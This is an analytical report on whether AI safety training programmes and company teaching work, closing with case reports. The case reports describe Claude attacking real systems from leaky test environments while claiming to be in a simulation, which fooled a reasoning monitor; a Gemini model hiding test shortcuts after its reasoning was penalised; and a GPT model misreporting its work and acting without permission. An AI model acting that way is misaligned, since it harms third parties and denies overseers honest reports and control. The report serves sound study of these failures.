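Holton and Yagudin consider 7.9% the most reasonable of these and estimate that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. The camp costs $60,000 to $300,000 a year to run and has about 100 participants, which works out to $6,000 to $60,000 for each new researcher. Holton writes that he had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, and was surprised to find several clear examples.

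The range is still a judgement, since there was no comparison group here either. The count is also imprecise, because 8 out of 101 has a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp has the same selection problem as BlueDot's course. Arb's directors are also alumni of the camp, and the camp's organisers could comment before publication, although Holton investigated independently.

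Leaving out people with AI research experience makes sense for counting newcomers, but it excludes the people who matter most for current practice. For example, the eight would not include a researcher who had spent five years making models more capable and then switched to making them safer.

### The audit of 17 programmes

AI Safety Camp is unusual in having published an outside assessment. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. The programmes included BlueDot, MATS, AI Safety Camp and fellowships for policy careers.

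| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before the programme ran | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

She estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes. She used AI to find the figures and checked each one against the programme's own page. The audit covers only published evidence, and MATS replied that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may be good, but other funders and applicants can't learn from them.

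Surveys of alumni are a poor substitute for a comparison group. MATS found that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor takes this as a sign of a selection effect, since such motivated people are the most likely to have entered the field on their own. That is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid for a good mentor may not have been able to find one alone.

A graduate's new job also adds nothing to the field if an equally good candidate would have taken it. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the fellowship with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with giving them a mentor's reference. Better skills can improve a graduate's work, but a stronger CV may only get them hired over someone else, unless it helps the employer pick the better person. MATS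 warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact.

### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

The auditor proposes using the applicants that these programmes turn away. Most programmes score their applicants and admit those above some level. Someone who just missed a place is probably much like someone who just got one, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the programme. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and define the effect as

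effect = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

X is the applicant's score, c is the cut-off, and Y is the outcome, such as whether the person works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome for people with score x. The first term is the value this average approaches as x falls towards c, and the second is the value it approaches as x rises towards c.

For example, suppose a fellowship admits everyone with at least 70 marks. Of those who scored 70 to 74, 40% later work on AI safety, compared with 30% of those who scored 65 to 69. Part of that gap would exist without the fellowship, because people with higher scores tend to be more likely to work on AI safety anyway. If the share rises by one percentage point per mark on both sides of the cut-off, the five marks between the two groups account for 5 of the 10 points. The remaining 5 points are the jump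 at the cut-off, which is the estimated effect of the fellowship.

Programmes could do this with past cohorts, using scores they already hold and careers listed on LinkedIn. They would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data, but nobody would have to answer a survey or give up a place.

The main obstacle is that the cohorts are small. With 50 people on each side, a gap between 40% and 30% has a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 29 points. Even a simple comparison would need about 350 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, and separating the jump from the trend would take more people. Among the fellowships in the audit, LASR Labs has 12 to 16 people in a cohort and ARENA has 30. The auditor therefore suggests pooling programmes, which would give a useful average but little information about any one programme.

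Admission is also more complicated than in the example. MATS (2026) analysed a round with about 2,200 applicants. MATS scored them centrally and let about 600 through to a final stage, where mentors ranked the people they wanted. About 120 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The cut-off at 600 is clear, but mentors almost never picked the people just above it, so comparing them with those just below would not measure the fellowship's effect. Comparing the last people to get offers with those on the waiting list would be more useful, although mentors may have had good reasons for preferring the people who got offers.

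The same analysis gives some reason to worry less about that order. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. A programming test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. If selection is this uncertain, many people just below the cutoff could have done as well as those just above it. However, the comparison covers only admitted people, who differ less from one another than applicants in general, and this makes any score look less informative.

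Rejected applicants can also apply again or join another fellowship. Comparing them with accepted applicants would then measure how much better one programme is than the next best option, and the difference could be near zero even if fellowships as a whole had a large effect.

### What the programmes reply

MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to bring in people who would never have come otherwise. This is a fair objection to counting only the people who would never have come. If BlueDot's course brought each of the 85 people with existing plans into the field six months sooner, it added more than 42 years of work. Twenty people who would not otherwise have joined, each staying for five years, would add 100 years. But measuring either effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without the program. In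 an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months and another 14% said by one to six months, but they were guessing at what would have happened otherwise. The auditor notes that researchers could directly measure how long accepted and rejected applicants take to get a first job.

Someone who works with ML4Good raised a different problem in a comment. He expects the best three participants in a class of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cut-off would never include them. The auditor replied that outstanding people are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cut-off. Nobody has evidence to settle this. A cut-off study would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should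 exist.

Randomising admissions would give a clearer answer, and one commenter suggested that MATS choose by lottery among its best applicants for a single round. MATS objected that its mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the strongest people, that results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that losing even part of a cohort matters a lot if very powerful AI is only a few years away. These objections are serious for a lottery over a whole cohort, but much weaker for one over the last few places, where the applicants are hard to tell apart. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in 2022 and 4.3% in 2025, so it should have many applicants who are nearly equal. None of the objections applies to looking up past applicants.

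Another commenter pointed out that programmes save employers effort by identifying good candidates, which would have value even if every graduate could have found the field alone. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

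### Persuading people who already work on AI

Career programmes mostly reach people who have chosen to apply. To find out how other AI researchers respond to arguments about risk, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them in early 2022. Nearly all were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading AI conferences. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on whether each argument was valid.

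Five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the people interviewed, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% that it had led them to take a new action at work. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.) These results are encouraging for a single conversation with people who had not asked for it, and the high response rate means the figures don't come only from enthusiasts.

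But the 15% is 12 people, who were answering a yes-or-no question emailed by the person who had interviewed them. They weren't asked what they had done, so the action could have been reading a paper or redesigning a model. On beliefs, respondents weren't asked whether they had become more or less worried. There was also no comparison group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed, some of whom might have reported new actions too in a year when AI was often in the news. About two thirds of the sample worked only in universities, so even a real effect might not carry over to engineers who have to ship a product.

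None of the people who took a new action had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. Gates concludes that it is hard to predict whom a conversation will affect, except for people who say at the time that they have changed their mind. Researchers who considered working on alignment wanted concrete problems close to their existing research and skills. A course for developers could therefore give each team an exercise on the kind of system it builds.

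In a pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, about 28 machine-learning researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. The participants preferred technical material by people in their own field. They often complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

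These ratings don't show which introduction was most persuasive, because the study didn't measure how much each one changed participants' views. People may like a text because it agrees with them, and some of the better-liked pieces were less direct about the risk of catastrophe. All the participants went through the material in the same order, so an early piece could have affected their opinion of a later one. One of the most popular items was Gates's own talk. Teachers can meet the demand for evidence more easily now than in 2022, because they can cite real cases, such as the models that broke out of their test environments.

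Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit, since closed for lack of funding, that offered individual calls to experienced machine-learning professionals. Arkose spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and it says that 78% reported that the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Such a percentage can leave out people who gave no feedback. At the time of an earlier appeal by Arkose, 52% of the people it had called had filled in the feedback form, and 79% of those reported an acceleration, which is 41% of everyone called. It is not known whether the people who didn't fill in the form benefited.

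### What graduates go on to build

These evaluations record jobs, publications, course projects and people's own accounts of what changed, but none measures what graduates built at AI companies. Ryan Kidd, writing on behalf of MATS, says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded organisations or teams in the field. Even if MATS caused all of those careers, the figures would not show whether any company's model became harder to misuse, or whether a company held back a release because of an alumnus's work.

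A programme that claims to make AI safer could follow some of its graduates who join AI companies and record which tests or safeguards they introduce, and whether the companies keep them. These records would miss some effects of graduates' research. For example, a fellow may publish a method for detecting deception in models that a company adopts three years later without hiring her. It would also be unfair to blame a course when a manager ignores a graduate's good advice.

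The effect on current developers would be easier to test. A company could offer its engineers BlueDot's 30-hour course during working hours, randomly choose half of the volunteers to take it first, and let the rest take it six months later. Before the second group started, reviewers who didn't know who had taken the course could check each volunteer's latest test environment or evaluation for faults. Companies that already train staff in-house could test that training the same way.

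## Surveys and interviews at AI companies

Large AI companies write at length about how they test their models but much less about what they teach the people who build them. Their published information about this teaching is mostly about attendance.

### What companies disclose about their training

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of "Trust Code", the company's course on business conduct. One of the course's most prominent topics is responsible AI, the industry's usual term for work on making systems safe, fair and accountable. In 2026 Microsoft added learning paths for different roles. Since January, a programme for its machine-learning and data staff has also held more than 45 sessions on responsible AI, with over 4,000 attendees. That averages about 90 per session, but the total may count people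 who attended several sessions more than once.

We can learn very little from the 99% completion rate for Microsoft's mandatory training. Microsoft had already reported 99% in its first annual report on responsible AI, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reveals that 99% of its employees completed mandatory training*. A rate that starts at 99% has almost no room to rise, so it can't show whether the training got better. It also includes everyone from engineers to salespeople, and the current course covers other kinds of conduct too.

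Microsoft's workshops on threat modelling look more useful. In threat modelling, a team lists in advance the ways a system could go wrong or be attacked. Microsoft developed a version for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools on a user's behalf. It covers risks such as an agent misusing a tool, gaining permissions it shouldn't have, or acting on false information an attacker has planted in its memory. More than 3,000 engineers attended the workshops. They teach a specific skill that engineers can apply to the product they are building, and Bullée and Junger's comparison of earlier studies favoured narrowly focused training.

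Microsoft reports that training sessions helped product teams find and reduce risks, but its account of the training includes no test scores or measure of the effect on products. The company probably has the records to look for an effect. Its red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, ran more than 100 operations in 2025, and its experts handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Microsoft could invite teams to the training in random order and check whether reviewers found fewer serious problems in the work of teams that had already attended.

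The same report describes a process in which employees answer a few factual questions about their product before a release, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Like the checklist in Šmarjov's study, this process still reaches people who have forgotten their training.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) covers testing, launch reviews and monitoring, including more than 350 exercises in which specialists tried to make its systems produce harmful content. The report doesn't describe any safety training for Google's staff, but Google may still provide some, since it has published courses for engineers on fairness and on the safer programming language Rust.

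OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's section on information security mentions a programme that "promotes security awareness across the organization", but doesn't explain how the programme does this or with what result. OpenAI expects to learn of safety incidents partly from employees' reports, along with automated monitoring and user complaints. Its plan for handling incidents therefore depends partly on what staff know, because they can only report incidents they recognise. OpenAI could test a course on recognising incidents by planting harmless signs of one and measuring how many trained and untrained staff report them, much as employers do with fake phishing emails.

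Companies can also make such disclosures in a common format, through a voluntary AI reporting framework run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The framework includes questions on staff training (Inside Global Tech, *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices*, 2025). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 organisations that filed reports in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The reports vary greatly in length; Anthropic's has 10 pages and Microsoft's has 60. If every company used the framework to report the same measure, such as the share of engineers who can find a planted fault in a test environment, outsiders could compare companies and follow them over time.

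### What the law asks for

Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems in the European Union have had a legal duty to educate staff. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks.

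In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the AI literacy duty with encouragement, to reduce paperwork, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for amendments that kept a duty on providers to help improve their staff's AI literacy, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* calls its requirements "softened". Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among employees and others acting on their behalf. But they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

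The change makes the duty easier to meet, and probably more realistic, because no employer can make sure everybody learns. But it also lets a company comply by arranging training, whether or not anyone learns from it. A general introduction to AI might be enough, even if it doesn't cover how to isolate a test environment. The duty does at least extend beyond employees, so it could cover contractors who build test environments.

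New York, California and Illinois have taken a different approach, with laws on what the largest developers publish, report or let others inspect. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | Main requirements | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
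| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | From January 2027 |
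| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Law from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

These state laws let a company choose whether to meet its obligations by teaching its engineers, changing its tools or hiring specialists. They may still create a need for teaching, because a company with 72 hours to report an incident has a strong reason to make sure its engineers recognise one. The laws also give managers a reason to set aside time for safety work, which a course for engineers can't do.

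A published framework can become a formality, just as a completion record can. An auditor who inspects the company's work is more likely to notice if its practice differs from the framework. Nobody can yet compare the laws by their results, since two of the three state laws haven't taken effect. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the contrast isn't simply between Europe and America, and Article 4 is only one part of the European approach.

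### What AI researchers know about safety

Teaching AI developers about safety risks can help only if they don't already know about them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. He asked them to rate how well they knew four AI safety ideas, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

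| Idea | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
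| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

(The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had even heard of instrumental convergence, but its results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

Field considers this a worrying gap. However, 43% of respondents also had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, and 41% with Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. Researchers specialise, and many don't know the terms of a neighbouring field. They may also know an idea without its name. Although only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

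The survey also provides little evidence about AI companies. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, so probably only 14 respondents came from industry. None of the questions tested a practical skill, such as designing a safety test. An engineer who had never heard of any of the four ideas might still know how to isolate a network.

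### Familiarity and concern

People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Respondents who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence" tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

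He calls the link strong, but a correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It also doesn't show that teaching people the terms would make them more concerned. Someone who already worries about AI has a reason to read about it and will learn the terms that way. A supervisor or friends who care about the subject could also lead someone both to learn the terms and to worry.

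Seven or eight safety researchers may account for much of the link between familiarity with safety terms and concern about catastrophic risks. Most of them came from a fellowship on AI risk in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow. They had chosen the field, presumably because AI risk concerned them, and their work had taught them the terms. On a scale where 5 is strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. If they also rated their familiarity with a term two points higher than everyone else did, and ratings typically spread by 1.3 points, their answers would produce a correlation of between −0.15 and −0.2 even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's views.

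Field ran one experiment on the effect of information, randomly assigning each respondent a short text and asking the same questions about AI risk before and after. Three of the texts were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED news article about AI that didn't mention extreme risks. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were not statistically significant.

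Field thinks people may have been defensive or found it hard to change their minds. The experiment was also very small. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so a comparison of any two texts has a margin of error of around 0.6 standard deviations either way, and the result is compatible with a useful effect or none. A text that took less than five minutes to read is also a poor test of what a 30-hour course can do.

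Some of the sceptics had read the argument and rejected it, so defining its terms would not persuade them. One complained that the text extrapolated from a few data points, and another that it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

More concern might not change much, because much of it already exists. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. People in industry rejected that idea more firmly than academics or safety researchers did, but with 14 people, that comparison is weak. If most developers already approve of safety work, something other than their opinion of it must explain why they sometimes don't do it.

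### What stops people who are already concerned

Several interview studies asked people in the technology industry what happened when they tried to act on a concern. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 responsible AI practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The interviewees most often complained about a lack of accountability, misaligned incentives, and poorly informed decisions about what to trade off against a product's performance. Their companies tended to react only to outside pressure. When asked what would help, they imagined companies that would count a product's effect on society among its results and look for harm before it happened.

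*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention for ethics at companies that organised their work around product launches. The companies also rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethics is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers needed and made it harder to learn who knew what. Without firm support from the company, individuals took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

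Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied software engineers more widely, including many outside AI and large technology companies. They analysed 115 survey responses and 21 interviews about ethical concerns the engineers had identified themselves, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because doing so went against their employer's incentives or because they couldn't risk their jobs. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot ethical problems isn't enough, and that engineers also need help to build the collective power to resolve them.

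These obstacles fall into four kinds, and a course for developers can do much more about some than about others.

| Obstacle | Example | What a course could do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A team doesn't know what it gives up when it favours performance | Remove much of it, if the course includes practice |
| Time | The launch date leaves no room for further checks | Very little, unless the manager who sets the date attends |
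| Rewards | The company rewards numerical targets that leave out harm | Teach people how to measure harm, but not make the company reward them for reducing it |
| Authority | An engineer can't change the product and may lose her job for objecting | Explain how to report a problem, but not give her a veto or protect her job |

Most of what the interviewees described belongs in the last three rows. This fits Gasiba and colleagues' survey, in which few developers blamed limited knowledge for not following secure-coding guidelines. It also suggests that a law or company policy can sometimes help where a course can't. For example, California's whistleblower protection reduces the personal risk of reporting a danger, though it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a launch. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, and a short lesson could tell staff that the policy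 exists.

If a manager makes trade-offs without knowing enough about safety risks, teaching her might also give her engineers more time, though that depends partly on her own targets.

The content of a course also matters. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI practitioners and people who teach them about responsible AI, and found that the teaching mostly treated the subject as a matter of computation or procedure. Such a course can show engineers how to calculate a fairness score or fill in a form, but is less likely to prepare them for a meeting where a product manager wants to launch despite their concerns.

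### What volunteers can and can't reveal

The interviews probably make a lack of knowledge look rarer than it is. Rakova, Ali and their colleagues spoke mainly to people who worked on responsible AI and already knew a lot about it. Widder and colleagues asked engineers about concerns they had identified themselves, which leaves out any risks they hadn't noticed. An engineer who connected a test environment to the internet by mistake would have had no concern to report. These studies are good evidence that knowledge is often not enough, but they can't show how often a lack of it causes harm.

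People who volunteer for an interview may also have had worse experiences than their colleagues, or feel more strongly about them. They describe events from their own side, and blaming a deadline or a manager is more comfortable than blaming their own lack of skill. Managers might remember the same disputes differently, perhaps as cases where the concern was mistaken or the fix would have cost too much. Still, incentives came up as an obstacle in all three studies, even though the studies recruited different people and asked different questions. A few disgruntled volunteers are therefore unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

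More recently, Axios reported in November 2026 that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. A course on why such models are dangerous would tell these employees little that is new.

A company could find out which obstacle matters most by examining a random sample of its recent tests and releases instead of surveying volunteers. Independent reviewers could look for safety checks that the teams had skipped, and the company could then ask everyone involved what they had known at the time, how long they had, and who could have insisted on the check. A course would be a sensible response if most teams hadn't known the check was necessary, but if they had known and run out of time, the company would do better to change the schedule.

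## Case reports from AI companies

Companies, courts and journalists have made public only a few safety decisions at AI companies, and these are not a random sample. In some cases, outsiders can tell whether the outcome depended on what people knew, on a technical check, or on someone with the authority to decide.

### The founding of OpenAI

Warnings about AI helped to create OpenAI, which now builds some of the most capable systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine far more capable than people could be catastrophic if it had the wrong goals. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman and others, recommended the book and wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, also praised the book, and in a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence,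 part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Three months later Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", run so that the technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In December 2015 the two men and several AI researchers launched OpenAI with pledges of $1 billion. Their announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, warned that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly".

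In one sense this education was very successful. The founders heard the argument, understood it, believed it and acted on it within about a year. They could act that quickly because they also had the money and authority, but they used them to build advanced AI themselves.

Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI research company, in 2014, and OpenAI's founders feared that a single company would control AI. They thought a nonprofit with no need to earn a return could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. If somebody was going to build advanced AI within a few decades anyway, staying out would only have left the work to people who worried less about the risks.

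Critics objected to OpenAI's launch almost immediately. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that publishing powerful AI would give it to careless people before anyone knew how to control it. In a January 2016 email to his fellow founders about the article, Ilya Sutskever agreed that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and Elon Musk replied "Yup". Their exchange addressed the objection to openness, but not the worry that another competitor would make everyone hurry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for more than a decade, later blamed the launch for replacing an early spirit of cooperation with rivalry over who would build it.

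Later events partly support both sides. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's managers treated it as an emergency and rushed to respond, as the critics would have expected. But researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so very capable models would probably have arrived without OpenAI, perhaps some years later. OpenAI's safety researchers also worked with DeepMind on training models from human feedback, which made models better at doing what people ask and much easier to sell.

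Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI, so its founding can't be counted as a success or a failure of the warnings. A similar case followed in 2021, when several OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety left to found Anthropic, which became another competitor.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch cheating, such as passing a test without solving the problem. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If developers penalise a model for mentioning a shortcut, it may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

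Google knew this and normally avoided penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. But *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised it. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled.

Google has both specialists and oversight. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, an internal council co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer evaluates its research and projects. Such a council can decide that nobody should penalise a model's written reasoning, but its members would not usually check which text each penalty in a training run applies to. Software could check this every time and block any run that broke the rule, much as secure defaults protect ordinary programmers from mistakes.

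Expertise probably mattered more after the mistake. A team that didn't know models can take shortcuts without mentioning them might have seen openly discussed shortcuts fall by 61% and concluded that the penalty was working. Google also measured the shortcuts that the model didn't mention, which a team would do only if it suspected there were some.

### Four incidents with one cause

In a similar case, Claude reached real systems from misconfigured test environments that belonged to a testing partner, which Anthropic names as Irregular. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which adds a fourth incident to the three it had disclosed in July and revises its explanation of them.

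The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic had first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, but that search left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

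Staff would have had trouble finding these incidents by reading through runs, even if they had been more careful. TechSpot reports that the three incidents disclosed in July occurred in six runs out of 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Checking whether an environment can reach the internet is much easier, because the result is the same whether or not Claude has misused the connection. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

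But isolation can't prevent every incident of this kind. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. A check for open connections would therefore have found nothing wrong. Preventing the incident would have required a better-behaved model, closer monitoring or a different decision about access.

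The revised explanation is also an example of people not using what they know. In July, Anthropic said that the incidents looked more like operational failures and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that Claude repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the model had been reckless. Anthropic says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

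Anthropic's own researchers had warned about this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The company says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It made the mistake under time pressure, even though it had some of the world's leading specialists on the question. Another course on the subject would not have given the company more time, but requiring a specialist to approve any public claim about a model's beliefs might have helped.

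Part of the problem was new to everyone, so a course for developers could not have included a test for it. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown misbehaviour this severe. The company had seen milder forms, but had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

Technical checks can fail too. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block dangerous actions as they happen worked reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, because Claude's claims to be in a simulation misled it. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The requirements rely on Anthropic's authority as a customer, and they affect a contractor's engineers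 whether or not those engineers have taken Anthropic's training.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, a safety test appears to have changed what OpenAI released. The company had planned to put a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. It dropped the release over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CNA.

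*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave in an interview. The model was less consistently honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. However, it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

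Knowledge, a test and authority all contributed. Researchers had to know that dishonest reports and unrequested actions were worth measuring. The test then showed that the new model was worse than one already on sale, which was harder for others to dismiss than a judgment about whether the model was "safe enough".

But someone still has to decide whether a test result should cancel a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That framework covers severe dangers, so OpenAI may have used another procedure for GPT-6.1 Astra. Either way, the researchers who raised the concerns needed someone above them to agree. Interviewees at other technology companies often described raising concerns without getting that agreement.

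The circumstances may have made agreement easier. OpenAI had paused some model work in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background an incident involving OpenAI's models and the company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) adds resignations and warnings from former researchers. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, as pressure on the industry was growing.

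Cancelling may also have been easier than usual. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026), so customers already had a new model. The company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If OpenAI had been selling an older model and had spare computing power, the same test scores might have led to a different decision. Customers waited only weeks for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

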